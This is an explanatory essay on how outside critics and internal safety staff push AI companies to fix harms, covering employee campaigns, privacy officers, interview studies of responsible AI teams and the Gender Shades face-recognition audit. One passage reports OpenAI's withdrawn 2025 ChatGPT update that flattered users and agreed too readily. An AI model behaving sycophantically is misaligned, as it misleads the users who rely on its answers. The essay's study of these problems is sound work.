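# How outside critics and internal safety staff change what AI companies do about harms

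## What internal staff and outside critics can each do, and what each lacks

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems sometimes release products that harm people. A face-recognition system may make more mistakes with dark-skinned faces than with light-skinned ones, or an advertising system may show housing offers to one racial group and hide them from another. Two groups try to get such harms fixed. Internal safety staff are employees whose job is to find or reduce harms from the company's AI. Their teams have names such as responsible AI, trust and safety (which deals with abuse of a product), alignment (which tries to make a system pursue the aims its makers intend) and investigations. Outside critics are researchers, journalists, civil society groups and affected people who press a company from outside. Neither group can usually order a fix. Managers and executives hold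 that authority, so both groups spend much of their effort trying to get others to act.

### Where the internal teams sit

In a typical technology company, a product manager oversees a product from idea to release, engineers build it, lawyers advise on legal risk, and executives set strategy and settle disputes. Safety staff work between these groups, testing systems, reporting what they find and recommending changes. But a product manager or an executive normally decides whether to delay a launch to make those changes.

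*Corporate Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Public Interest* (Cihon, Schuett and Baum, 2021), a survey of who can influence AI companies, lists several internal teams that existed at the time. Microsoft had an advisory committee on AI ethics and a separate Office of Responsible AI for compliance. Google had a Responsible Innovation Team and, inside its cloud business, a working group on its AI principles. At Facebook, policy managers worked with product teams on fairness. Some companies also appointed outside advisers. Axon, which sells equipment to police forces, followed its ethics board's advice not to sell them face recognition. Google disbanded an external advisory council soon after launching it, amid an outcry over its members.

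The arrangements change often. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported that in July 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was merging safety and research under a new vice-president role as its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, prepared to leave. *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (Chen, 2026) also described one executive in charge of both sets of teams. The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from models, but OpenAI says the team remains, as Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI preparedness team*. Outsiders have no organisation chart to check the two accounts against, and even an accurate chart would not show whose objection can delay a release.

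### What each side holds

Internal staff can examine data that the company never publishes and test a system before anyone uses it. Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021) named both advantages in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, and added that internal teams can build the processes through which a company takes responsibility for its effects. Internal staff also work alongside the engineers who would fix the problems they find.

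Cihon, Schuett and Baum divide the life of an AI system into four phases: research and design, testing, production, and operation. Workers tend to have the most direct influence in the early phases, when they choose data and methods, while press coverage and public attention concentrate on the late phases, when people already use the product. Outside critics may therefore learn of a flaw only after it has hurt someone, even if an engineer could have removed it by choosing different data.

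Employees lack freedom to speak. Partnership on AI is a nonprofit whose members include AI companies and civil society groups. Its *Challenges for Responsible AI Practitioners and the Importance of Solidarity* reports the views of participants in a workshop at a machine-learning conference. They thought outside groups could press more freely than employees who fear repercussions, and could gain momentum by building coalitions. Nobody measured the effect, but these opinions fit a pattern in the survey by Cihon, Schuett and Baum, in which actions that are riskier for workers tend to have more effect on the company. Raising a concern in a project meeting carries little risk and leaves no public trace. Contacts at AI companies told the three researchers that it happens often. Open letters and walkouts are rarer and far better documented, so any history written from public sources will understate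 the role of quiet conversations.

Outside critics can also produce evidence from studies that the company did not design and cannot withhold. For example, the nonprofit Upturn, working with university researchers, documented discrimination in how Facebook delivered housing advertisements, which people had suspected but not shown. The public would have trusted the company's own assurance that its system was fair less, because the company has a stake in the answer.

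The credibility of outside critics is fragile, because some nonprofits take money from AI companies, which creates a conflict of interest. Many news organisations have also cut investigative reporting. Public attention tends to go to famous brands and easily understood harms, so a company that sells an obscure system to other businesses may face very little of it. Critics who win a promise from a company usually cannot see whether its engineers carried it out.

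### Change in small steps from inside

Employees without formal authority can still change a company, though slowly. *The Tempered Radicals* (Meyerson, 2004) is named for insiders, often successful in their jobs, who want their organisation to behave differently and push it in small, persistent steps. Meyerson and Maureen Scully developed the idea as graduate students, from 30 interviews with people in many occupations. From 1995 Meyerson interviewed another 182 people in three companies, and 56 professionals who described themselves as change agents.

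One method Meyerson found was the "small win". An environmental activist persuaded her employer to put recycling bins under desks, set computers to switch off automatically and buy fair-trade coffee. Each request was too minor to provoke resistance, and together they got colleagues talking about what else might change. Rakova and colleagues apply the idea to AI staff, who may want to change their company but also need a career there, and whose incentives may not reward the change.

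According to Meyerson, a significant shift in policy or resources usually takes collective action, not only small wins. Executives at the technology company Hewlett-Packard, for example, had decided against benefits for the partners of gay employees. Barbara Waugh, personnel director of the company's research laboratories, collected staff accounts of how homophobia had affected their work and turned them into a 25-minute play. Thirteen employees performed it for the personnel managers, while a chorus read out the names of competitors that already offered the benefits. Two weeks later they performed it for the chief executive. The company reversed its decision within six months, after some 60 performances.

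The play combined employees' stories with a chorus pointing out that rival companies already offered what Hewlett-Packard had refused. The audience met the stories with silence, then applause and some tears, and a vice president concluded that homophobia was not the company's way. Meyerson's cases are all successes, told largely by the people who brought them about, so they are good evidence of how such a campaign works but not of how often it succeeds.

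### What gave privacy officers their authority

Corporate privacy is a useful precedent because researchers have studied how its internal specialists became prominent. Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan of the University of California, Berkeley, interviewed chief privacy officers, the executives responsible for how a company handles personal data, to learn why leading US companies had come to take privacy seriously although the law remained patchy. Their paper *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* points to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC, the US consumer-protection agency), privacy advocates, market and media pressure, and the growth of a privacy profession.

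Bamberger and Mulligan (2013), in *Privacy in Europe*, explain how outside pressure affected the way companies handled privacy. The FTC enforces a broad ban on "unfair and deceptive" practices, so a company could obey every specific privacy statute and still face a case. Advocacy groups could bring complaints to the agency and make their case to the press and the industry at its workshops. Laws in forty-five states made companies disclose data breaches, so lapses that nobody would have noticed became news. Executives could not look up the right answer in a statute, so they had to rely on a privacy officer who knew what regulators, advocates and customers expected, which gave the officer power. These officers spent about half their time with people outside the company. Inside it, they placed trained staff in the business units. One officer had 20 people working only on privacy and directed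 300 more across the company.

Germany is close to a test of the argument. Its law had long required many companies to appoint a data protection officer, and officers at the leading companies had recently gained authority and resources even though that requirement had not changed. Bamberger and Mulligan's interviews suggest that the law often secured an office with some influence, and that publicity, penalties and data breaches then raised the risk to the company's reputation and gave the office its full influence.

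In an interview with the law professor Daniel Solove, the two researchers cited Yahoo as an example. In 2004 Yahoo gave the Chinese government information that identified the journalist Shi Tao, who went to prison. A congressional hearing, lawsuits and wide condemnation followed. Several years later Yahoo fought the US National Security Agency's demands for customer data in a secret court. The researchers said the law had not changed in between, but Yahoo had given its privacy staff more power and money and started a human rights programme.

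Bamberger and Mulligan warn against generalising their findings to ordinary companies, because they deliberately interviewed privacy officers whom others in the field regarded as leaders. Waldman (2018), in *Designing Without Privacy*, found that privacy officers' ideas often did not reach the people building the products. Many of the engineers and lawyers Waldman interviewed thought privacy meant giving users notice or encrypting data. Few engineers could remember discussing privacy one-on-one with a lawyer or privacy specialist at work. Companies where regulators had intervened strongly did better at designing privacy into their products.

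Outside pressure raised the internal specialist's rank, and the specialist then needed people close to the engineers. OpenAI's merger of safety with research could therefore help or hinder safety work. It may bring safety staff closer to the people who build the models, but the executive who speaks for safety will also be responsible for research progress.

### How workers, journalists, nonprofits and investors combined

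Cihon, Schuett and Baum considered a wider range of groups in their study of AI companies. They count managers, workers and investors as insiders. Their outsiders are business partners and competitors, industry consortia, nonprofits, the public, the media and governments.

More than once at Google, a worker who knew about a controversial project told a journalist. Once the story was published, other workers could object openly without being the first to reveal the project. An open letter then turned their objections into a demand that management had to accept or refuse. In 2018 the news site The Intercept reported that Google was working on Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China. More than 1,000 employees signed a letter against it, and management later ended the project. Google's withdrawal from a US military contract to classify drone video followed a similar course.

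Letters failed at other companies. Microsoft employees asked the company to drop its bid for a large Defense Department cloud contract. Microsoft kept bidding, though its president responded by setting out the company's policy on military work. About 6,000 Amazon employees signed a letter asking the company to stop using AI for oil extraction, and shareholders filed a resolution making the same case, but Amazon did not stop. The number of signatures clearly did not determine the outcome, even allowing for Amazon's much larger workforce. Cihon, Schuett and Baum attributed much of workers' influence to a shortage of AI talent, which makes people hard to replace, and expected that influence to fade if the shortage eased. The shortage explains why managers listen at all, but not why Google gave way and Amazon refused.

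In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organisation, campaigned against the sale of Amazon's face-recognition service to governments, using its own research and earlier academic work on bias in such systems. Hundreds of Amazon employees signed a letter against sales to police. In 2019 shareholders asked the board to prohibit sales to government agencies, and in 2020 they asked for an independent study of the service. Amazon tried to block the vote, but the US financial regulator did not let it. Both resolutions failed, and the ACLU called its own campaign unsuccessful.

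Then police in Minneapolis killed George Floyd, and protests spread across the country. IBM announced that it would no longer sell face recognition to police, and Amazon and then Microsoft soon followed. Cihon, Schuett and Baum suggest that the ACLU campaign and the research behind it "may have laid the groundwork" for Amazon's decision. They are right to be cautious. Each company might have moved without the others, although Microsoft's president referred to the steps IBM and Amazon had taken. The earlier work plausibly made the objection familiar, so that when the protests came, executives already knew which product critics wanted them to stop selling.

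In this account, investors are the weakest of the four groups. Shareholder resolutions rarely bind a company even when they pass, and at Alphabet, Google's parent, the founders hold a majority of the votes. A proposal there for a board committee on risks to society failed partly because the founders did not support it.

Some outside groups influence companies by cooperating with them. When OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages in 2019, out of concern about misuse, Partnership on AI hosted discussions about publishing risky research. It later advised the software company Salesforce on releasing a model of its own. Such cooperation can achieve only what the company is willing to do. Critics who run hostile campaigns can ask for more, but they may achieve nothing or harden the opposition. Cihon, Schuett and Baum say the choice depends on the circumstances. Their paper does not evaluate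 how effective each kind of intervention is, according to a summary by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (2021), one of the organisations behind it.

### The kinds of change a company can make

"The company changed" can mean very different things. Cihon, Schuett and Baum distinguish the policies, processes and structures that managers can set up. Rakova and colleagues group the early successes of responsible AI work into changes to policy and process, new tools, and direct fixes to products. If tools count as part of the processes that use them, and structures as staff and budget, the two lists together cover four kinds of change: policies, processes, staff and budget, and product fixes. Withdrawing a product is a fifth.

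| Kind of change | What the company does | Example | How it can fall short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product fix | Alters one system to stop one harm | Google Photos labelled a dark-skinned person as a gorilla; Google removed the names of primates from its labels | The cause remains, in this product or in others |
| Written policy | States what it will and will not do | AI ethics guidelines at Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI | Nobody applies it to daily work |
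| Standing process | Adds a check that projects or sales must pass | Microsoft vetted buyers of face recognition and refused a Californian police agency | The check never stops anything |
| Staff and budget | Gives people the time, money and rank to work on the harm | Yahoo strengthened its privacy staff after the Shi Tao case | A later reorganisation removes them |
| Withdrawal | Stops offering the product, to everyone or to some customers | Google ended Dragonfly | The product returns in another form, as Google's Glass headset did for industrial users |

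Any of the five can be cosmetic, meaning that it is visible but leaves the harmful practice as it was. Cihon, Schuett and Baum's test is whether an effort affects at least one phase in the life of a system, because otherwise no actual system changes. A set of principles fails this test until someone designs, tests or sells a product differently because of it. The Google Photos fix narrowly passes because users stopped seeing the insulting label, but deleting it did not help the software tell people from animals.

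A formal commitment does not guarantee that a change will last after public attention has moved on. Facebook settled with the FTC in 2011 over accusations that it had violated its own privacy policy. According to Cihon, Schuett and Baum, the violations continued, most notoriously in the Cambridge Analytica scandal of 2018. Facebook settled again in 2019, this time for $5 billion and under strict monitoring. Its profit that year was nearly $18.5 billion.

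## What stops internal staff from getting a known harm fixed

After an employee notices that a product harms people, the concern can stall at several steps without anyone rejecting it. Someone has to take responsibility for the problem, and someone has to show how serious it is, usually with a number. Engineers need time to change the system, and a manager has to decide that the change is worth its downsides, including any delay to a launch.

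### Who has described the obstacles

Most of the evidence comes from interviews with staff who raise concerns about harms. Rakova and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019. About a quarter of them had started their responsible AI work within the past year. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, 21 of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. Both teams found some participants through earlier interviewees, so the samples may lean towards people who know each other and share a view of their employers.

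Ali and colleagues approached more than 150 people. Many declined, some because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers, so the people with the most to lose are probably missing. The researchers told participants that the study was about barriers to AI ethics work, which may have led them to report more complaints than successes. The interviewees worked at companies with about 6,000 employees or more, which excluded OpenAI and Anthropic. Both were much smaller then but now build some of the most capable AI models.

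Managers rarely gave their side, but one director at a large technology company, whom Ali and colleagues call Siva, said he had never needed to consult the fairness team. His reasons were that small teams could not keep auditing every product and that each product team had its own standards and launch reviews. He also said ethical problems rarely surfaced because the company was well managed. Academics, however, had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms. Siva was right that a few specialists cannot inspect everything a large company makes, but his alternative depends on product teams spotting harms that he had missed and outsiders had noticed.

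### Noticing the harm and finding an owner

Staff mostly find the harms they are looking for. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) reports interviews with 17 people in China involved in red teaming, which means deliberately attacking an AI system to see what harm it can produce. One expert who was testing a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat them. A test like that misses any harm not on the list.

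A known harm can go unfixed when no one is responsible for fixing it. One of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed said that when questions about unfair algorithms came up, so did the question "Whose job is this?" Often it was no one's job. Of the 26 people interviewed, 14 worked on their projects alone, and 11 did the work as volunteers on top of their official jobs. Several organisations set up a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models that were about to go into use. Some volunteers had trouble explaining this work in their performance reviews because it was not what the company had hired them to do.

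Ali and colleagues heard that some product teams at companies with ethics specialists tried to pass all ethics problems to them, even when only the product team understood the model well enough to fix it. The researchers also contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology firms. Of the six who replied, only one had heard of a responsible AI or AI ethics team at their company. Six acquaintances are too few to estimate how common this is, but a product manager who does not know that the team exists will not bring it a problem.

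### Putting a number on the harm

Technology companies base many decisions on measurements, and harms are often hard to measure. Most of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed said the lack of suitable metrics was one of their biggest difficulties. Product teams tracked clicks, new users and the rate at which customers left, and staff had to translate their work into those metrics even when the metrics did not fit. Some thought a misleading metric was more dangerous than having none. Companies also sometimes lacked the data to check for a harm. A company that does not know its users' race, for example, may be unable to tell whether a system treats one race worse.

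Staff can measure unfairness well and still not know how much is too much. One of the specialists in the study by Ali and colleagues recommended software that shows how well a model works for different groups of people. The engineers asked what score they had to reach, such as 80% or 85%. Often there was no legal standard or agreed answer. The question was reasonable, because without a target the engineers could not know when they had finished and had little reason to start.

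James, an intern at a company that made its money from keeping people engaged, described a harder test. His team wanted to slow some features down to reduce harm, but had to show that the company would lose more money by leaving them alone than by slowing them. That meant predicting the future, and James saw no evidence strong enough to do that while he was there. Meanwhile, the company carried on as before. It therefore required much stronger evidence for slowing a feature than for keeping it running.

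OpenAI has described a similar failure. In spring 2025 it released, and then withdrew, a ChatGPT update that was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy*, some expert testers had said before the launch that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Researchers at the company were already studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but that work was not yet part of the launch process, and no launch test tracked sycophancy. The tests OpenAI did run looked good, and users who tried the update seemed to like it, so the company went ahead with the launch, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

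Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, thought the biggest mistake was to let automated tests and user trials overrule the testers' impressions. OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy tests to its launch process. These may catch another sycophantic model, but they will not help with other faults that testers can sense and nobody yet knows how to measure.

### Getting engineers' time

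Fixing a model can require new training data, people to relabel the old data, or staff to run a fairness test. For the specialists Ali and colleagues interviewed, the product manager usually controlled the budget and the schedule. Sam, who had worked at a large technology company, recalled usually being told, "We don't have time for this, we have to get to launch." Even so, most of the specialists described engineers and product managers as agreeable, and some were surprised by how warmly colleagues received them.

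Senior leaders set those launch dates, partly to beat investors' expectations. Specialists who could not order the work had to ask for it as a favour. Ayesha, who had worked at several technology companies, said she was supposed to message engineers, but not too much. Some specialists spent their effort on the teams that cared and gave up on the rest, so whether a harm got fixed could depend on which team had built the product.

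The favours took more work to grant because product teams often called in the specialists after training a model and shortly before its release, when a change of direction meant redoing months of work. Specialists who joined while a product was still an idea reported better experiences, because they could shape it before anyone had put much work into it.

The interviews by Ren and colleagues suggest that late testing is still common. Eleven of their interviewees said red teaming began after the software was built, and four said it sometimes came just before release. In one exercise, testers of weather-prediction software got into the system and paused the sensors connected to it. Company leaders were furious and ordered them to stop. The engineers defending the system could not fix the weakness, which lay in its basic design. Another tester said his boss hinted on the fifth day of an exercise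 that the testers should let the defenders win to save trouble later. In both cases the tests worked, but the results were unwelcome because acting on them would have meant rebuilding a nearly finished product.

The favours also depended on people staying in the same jobs. Technology companies reorganise often because they believe this makes them faster. After a reorganisation, a specialist who has spent months winning a product team's trust may have to start again with people they don't know. James had three bosses in a three-month internship and could not find out which projects others had already tried.

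### Getting a decision

Even when a concern has an owner, some evidence and a possible fix, it still has to be escalated to someone with the authority to approve the fix. One data scientist whom Rakova and colleagues interviewed said, "More senior people are making the decisions," and had struggled to communicate ethical concerns between managers and the responsible AI team. Others said colleagues listened to them because they were senior, which suggests that a junior employee giving the same warning might have been ignored. Morgan, a former ethics worker interviewed by Ali and colleagues, said that sometimes no vice president would support the team if it got in the way of a launch.

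Stanford HAI's *Ethics Teams in Tech Are Stymied by Lack of Support* (2023), a summary of the same research by the university's AI institute, lists several ways a product could go out without the specialists' input. Some product teams refused to work with them, and they had no power to insist. Others invited them so late that there was time for only a few of the necessary fixes. Sometimes the specialists asked for a delay and the manager in charge said no. Those cases are overruled warnings, meaning that someone with authority considered a recommendation from internal staff and declined it. That person can explain the decision later, whereas there may be no decision to explain when a concern stalls earlier.

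Managers may sometimes be right to refuse, because delays have drawbacks and specialists can overestimate risks. None of these interview studies measured how often a declined warning later proved correct, so they show that staff lack authority but not how much harm staff would have prevented with more of it.

Some organisations give reviewers the power to stop a system. Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort (2024), in *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance*, interviewed 17 people who worked with AI or data science in companies, government, nonprofits and universities. Eight had an internal board that reviewed algorithms. Five of these boards, all in health or finance, could decide whether a project went ahead. The other three, including the single board at a technology company, could only advise.

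Banks and hospitals were already used to internal checks, so a board for algorithms fitted in easily. Even so, 13 of the 17 interviewees said that tension between responsible AI and profit was an obstacle. But two interviewees, from finance and health care, said their organisations would not compromise on these checks even when they were expensive. The sample is too small to compare industries properly, but it shows that binding reviews can work in some commercial settings.

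In 2019, pressure from outside the company led to decisions more often than pressure from inside. When Rakova and colleagues asked how their organisations acted, interviewees most often described them as reactive. The strongest incentives were disastrous press coverage and the media's shrinking tolerance for the status quo. Some staff raised the threat of bad coverage before any story existed, by asking in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out. Fewer interviewees described organisations that looked for problems before release.

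The researchers then presented their early findings at the conference workshop whose participants thought outsiders could press a company more freely than its employees could. The participants discussed in 13 small groups how an imaginary AI company might do better. One recommendation was to coordinate pressure from inside and outside the company. Several groups also wanted people at every level, from individual employees to board members, to be able to veto building a system at all, with nobody able to overrule them. The participants had chosen to come to a workshop on responsible AI, so they were likely to favour such a power, and nobody tested how it would work. A veto held by every employee would also let any one of them block a product, which helps to explain why executives have not offered it.

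### The risk to the person who speaks

Because the process depends so much on individuals, they also bear the risk when it goes wrong. Sam said it was risky to push very loudly for a product to be slowed or stopped, because the process had no place for that. Dave had started the AI ethics work at his company and left it. He realised that if a serious problem appeared close to a launch, he would have to become the whistleblower, without protection. He also thought companies put people in the position of telling a team to cancel its product when those people were too junior to make that decision.

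Many of Ali and colleagues' interviewees said that the pressure fell harder on staff from marginalised groups, who were more likely to see the work as a vocation. They often mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google in 2020 made headlines. Even if companies rarely retaliate against employees for raising concerns, one famous case can make others cautious, whatever the company says about it.

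An employee's career can suffer even when no one intends to punish them. Companies judged people by their contribution to launches and business targets, so someone who spent time on a fairness problem could miss out on a promotion. One interviewee in Hadley and colleagues' study said that responsible AI staff were often among the first to lose their jobs, because companies assessed them with measures designed for people who write code. Staff who prevent a harm have little to show for it in a performance review. Some of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed in late 2019 had left their organisations by October 2020, although the researchers did not establish why.

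Junior staff can find a flaw as well as anyone, but they are in an even weaker position to insist that a senior colleague fix it. In one government project described to Ren and colleagues, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers who were defending the system. In another, the whole testing team was four part-time interns.

### What had changed by 2026

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, August 2026) reviewed 161 studies, published between 2019 and August 2025, of people who work on AI in companies. The early steps had become easier. Studies from before 2023 mostly described individual advocates improvising. Later ones describe dedicated jobs, internal policies and cross-department committees, so it is clear more often than in 2019 whose job it is to deal with a harm. Awareness had grown too. For one of the studies, Vaast returned in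 2023 to 26 people first interviewed in 2020, and they saw a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as important.

Measurement has improved less evenly. Some companies now routinely test for unfairness, and some consider it while still defining what a product should do. Many staff use published fairness software that few had heard of before 2022. But some people applied every metric in a toolkit without understanding what each one meant, then used the results to argue that their model was fair. Generative AI, which produces text or images, has made unfairness harder to measure because the range of possible outputs is enormous and it is often unclear whom they affect.

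Internal staff still have too little time and authority. More than 120 of the 161 papers report that companies often put other AI development ahead of this work. Teams are short of staff, tight deadlines allow only shallow testing, and leaders push back when a fix costs money or delays a release. The problem is worse at start-ups, which may be struggling to survive. Rakova and colleagues and Ali and colleagues reported similar findings years earlier. The figure counts papers rather than companies and includes some of the early studies, so it cannot show whether the problem has eased since 2019.

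Outside pressure can change what companies do before a scandal occurs. Deng and colleagues found that firms often write policies and hire staff because they expect a law, before any regulator enforces it. The reviewers warn that this pressure can also produce "symbolic compliance", in which a company sets up committees and paperwork that satisfy a regulator without changing what it releases. An engineer in the study by Ren and colleagues said her company aimed only to be the second least compliant on AI safety, because it did not want to be the least.

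Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and all nine had published studies that qualified for inclusion, so they were partly assessing their own field and, in some cases, their employer's industry. Only nine papers included participants from Asia. Most of the studies concerned older kinds of AI that sort or predict, and the reviewers call for research inside frontier laboratories, where the speed of work and the stakes may create different problems.

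For those laboratories, much of the current evidence comes from journalists. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources, who said that the gap between the power of AI and human control over it was widening dangerously fast. Employees at the two companies feared that some unreleased models were too powerful ever to release. If the report is right, these companies have people who notice dangers, but those people may not have the authority to hold a model back.

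## Producing outside evidence that company engineers can act on

A company that receives a complaint about a product has to find out whether the complaint is true, which system is at fault and what would count as fixing it. Outside researchers can do much of that work in advance. They can name the product, describe a test that the company's engineers can repeat, measure a gap in performance and identify the people for whom the product works less well.

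An outsider who builds a test for a harm gives internal staff a baseline and a way to measure progress, both of which they often lack. Naming several rival products in the same study adds pressure, because each company can see how the others did.

Gender Shades, a 2018 study of commercial face-analysis software, did all of this. It was an external audit, a test of a company's system designed and run by people the company does not employ. Researchers later followed up, which is rare, to see what the companies had done.

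### Choosing the faces

Joy Buolamwini, a computer scientist at MIT, discovered by chance that some commercial software did not work reliably on darker-skinned people. She was a graduate student building an art installation that used the software to follow people's head movements, and her team had to ask a lighter-skinned member to demonstrate it in public. Buolamwini, who is black, then sent photos of herself to several commercial programs. According to MIT Media Lab's *Study finds gender and skin-type bias in commercial artificial-intelligence systems*, some found no face, and the others kept getting her gender wrong.

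A company could dismiss one person's photos as bad luck, or point to good scores on benchmarks, the standard collections of test photos. But *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) showed that the people in those benchmarks were mostly light-skinned. Light-skinned people made up 79.6% of one benchmark, which a US government agency had released as a geographically diverse set, and 86.2% of another. Darker-skinned women made up 4.4% of the government set.

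The two researchers therefore made their own benchmark from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These countries had many women in parliament, and people's skin was generally dark in the three African countries and light in the three Nordic ones. A dermatologist assigned each face to one of the six types on the Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to judge the risk of skin cancer. The researchers classed the first three types as lighter and the last three as darker, then divided the people into four subgroups by skin type and gender. The software they tested labelled faces only "male" or "female", so the audit used the same two labels and could not show how well the software worked for transgender people.

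In April and May 2017, the auditors ran the portraits through products from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a service of the Chinese company Megvii. Each company offered its software to developers through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send photos to another and get answers back. The auditors used the APIs as any developer would, so they didn't need the companies' help. They had chosen well-lit photos of people facing the camera, so the software would probably do worse on everyday pictures.

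### How an average hides the gap

IBM's system labelled 87.9% of the faces correctly, but it misclassified 34.7% of the darker-skinned women and only 0.3% of the lighter-skinned men, a gap of 34.4 percentage points. The overall error rate averages the four subgroups' rates, weighted by each subgroup's share of the benchmark.

| Subgroup | Share of benchmark | IBM's error rate in 2017 | Contribution to overall error (percentage points) |
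|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 21.3% | 34.7% | 7.39 |
| Darker-skinned men | 25.0% | 12.0% | 3.00 |
| Lighter-skinned women | 23.3% | 7.1% | 1.65 |
| Lighter-skinned men | 30.3% | 0.3% | 0.09 |
| Everyone | 100% | 12.1% | 12.13 |

Darker-skinned women were about a fifth of the people in the test, but about 61% of the errors involved them. The overall error rate would have been lower if the test had included fewer of them. If IBM's system had made errors at the same rate for each of the four groups on the government benchmark, where 59.4% of the people were lighter-skinned men, its overall error rate would have been about 5%, even though it would have worked no better for anyone.

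Checking skin type and gender separately can also mislead. Face++ misclassified 16.5% of darker-skinned people, but its error rate was 0.7% for darker-skinned men and 34.5% for darker-skinned women. Microsoft's system, the most accurate of the three, misclassified 20.8% of darker-skinned women and none of the lighter-skinned men.

Poor photos cannot fully explain the gap, although the European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this with the South African portraits, which were similar in quality to the European ones and included both lighter- and darker-skinned people. The only people Microsoft's system misclassified in these portraits were darker-skinned women. The researchers noted that skin colour might not be the whole cause either. The software might also have been trained on too few examples of certain face shapes or hairstyles.

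### What the companies said

In the week before Christmas 2017, the auditors sent the three companies the results and told them when the study would become public. They borrowed this practice from computer security, where researchers often report a flaw privately before publishing it. The New York Times reported the findings on February 9, 2018, and Buolamwini presented the paper at a conference two weeks later.

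IBM replied that it had already spent nine months on a more accurate version with different training data, and would release it within weeks. Buolamwini published the reply on the question-and-answer page of MIT Media Lab's *Gender Shades* project. Microsoft told her that it had taken steps to improve accuracy and was investing in research on removing bias. Face++ had not answered by February 6.

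Ruchir Puri, chief architect of IBM's Watson AI system, told MIT Media Lab that the new model used a different underlying neural network and half a million images with a better balance of people. He said the model "isn't specifically a response to" Buolamwini's paper, but that IBM had tested it against her benchmark because she was raising important points.

IBM reported that its new version misclassified 3.46% of darker-skinned women. When the auditors tested the system that August, they got 16.97%, nearly five times as much. They traced the difference to how IBM counted errors. IBM had counted only answers to which the software gave a confidence score above 99%, while the auditors had counted every answer. In the 2017 test, IBM's confidence scores had been lowest for darker-skinned women, so leaving out uncertain answers would tend to exclude the group for whom the software worked worst.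 A test that others can rerun therefore has to specify how to treat uncertain answers as well as which photos to use.

### The retest in August 2018

In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini repeated the audit with the same portraits and found that all three companies had released new versions within seven months. IBM was first, 66 days after receiving notice. Microsoft and Face++ followed in late June 2018, one day apart. The retest also covered two companies that the first study had not named, Amazon and the small face-recognition company Kairos.

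| Company | Error for darker-skinned women, 2017 | Same, August 2018 | Gap between best and worst subgroup, 2017 (points) | Same, August 2018 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 34.7% | 16.97% | 34.4 | 16.71 |
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.52% | 20.8 | 1.52 |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| Amazon | Not measured | 31.37% | Not measured | 31.37 |
| Kairos | Not measured | 22.50% | Not measured | 22.50 |

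Raji and Buolamwini report that error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7% to 30.4%, by which they mean percentage points. IBM's error rate for this group fell by 17.7 points, or about half, and Microsoft's fell by 19.3 points, or more than nine-tenths. The systems also became more accurate overall, so the companies had not reduced the gap by making the software worse for other people. But darker-skinned women still had the highest error rate in all three systems.

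Amazon's overall error rate was 8.66%, lower than IBM's in 2017. Its system misclassified almost a third of darker-skinned women but no lighter-skinned men.

### Whether the audit caused the fixes

The timing and pattern suggest that the audit had an effect. The named companies improved most for the subgroup that the audit had singled out, and IBM and Microsoft referred to the study when they announced their new versions. Companies the audit had not named had much larger gaps than Microsoft and Face++.

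That comparison is weaker than it looks, because nobody tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, and they might have been improving just as fast from a worse start. This seems unlikely for Amazon, because if its error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen by as many points as the named companies' rates did, it would have started at between 49% and 62%, no better than random guessing. But the auditors chose the two companies deliberately, Amazon because police were using its software and Kairos because its founder had spoken publicly about the first study. Kairos therefore knew about the problem, and its error rate was still 22.5%.

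IBM's account raises a different doubt because it dates the start of the work to about May 2017, nine months before February 2018. The auditors were then still running their first test and had told the companies nothing. If IBM's dates are right, the audit did not start the work, though it may have affected how IBM tested the new model and how soon it released it. IBM had an interest in saying that it was already fixing the problem, and outsiders have no project records to check this against.

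Microsoft described its internal work more fully when it announced its update in June 2018. The team that built the face software had worked with the company's own fairness specialists, including the researcher Hanna Wallach. They discussed how to detect bias, collect more varied photos and test a system before release. The team then expanded its training and test data, began collecting photos with skin tone, gender and age in mind, and improved the part of the software that identifies gender. Cornelia Carapcea, a manager on the product side, said the specialists had helped create a dataset "that held us accountable across skin tones".

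Microsoft therefore already employed people who knew how to fix the problem. In its announcement, it presented the update as an answer to "recent concerns" about such software, but did not say when the work began, whether the specialists had asked for it before the audit, or whether anyone had resisted. An announcement written for customers would probably leave out any earlier refusal. Outside critics and company staff were also not entirely separate groups. Timnit Gebru, Buolamwini's co-author, did the research as a Stanford student but was working at Microsoft Research by the time it was published.

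The audit probably sped up and directed work that at least one company had already begun. There is stronger evidence that the companies could greatly reduce the gap within months once they gave it priority.

### Amazon's objections

Amazon, which makes the face software Rekognition, rejected the retest as soon as it became public in January 2019. Matt Wood, who ran artificial intelligence at the company's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), called the paper "misleading" in AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*.

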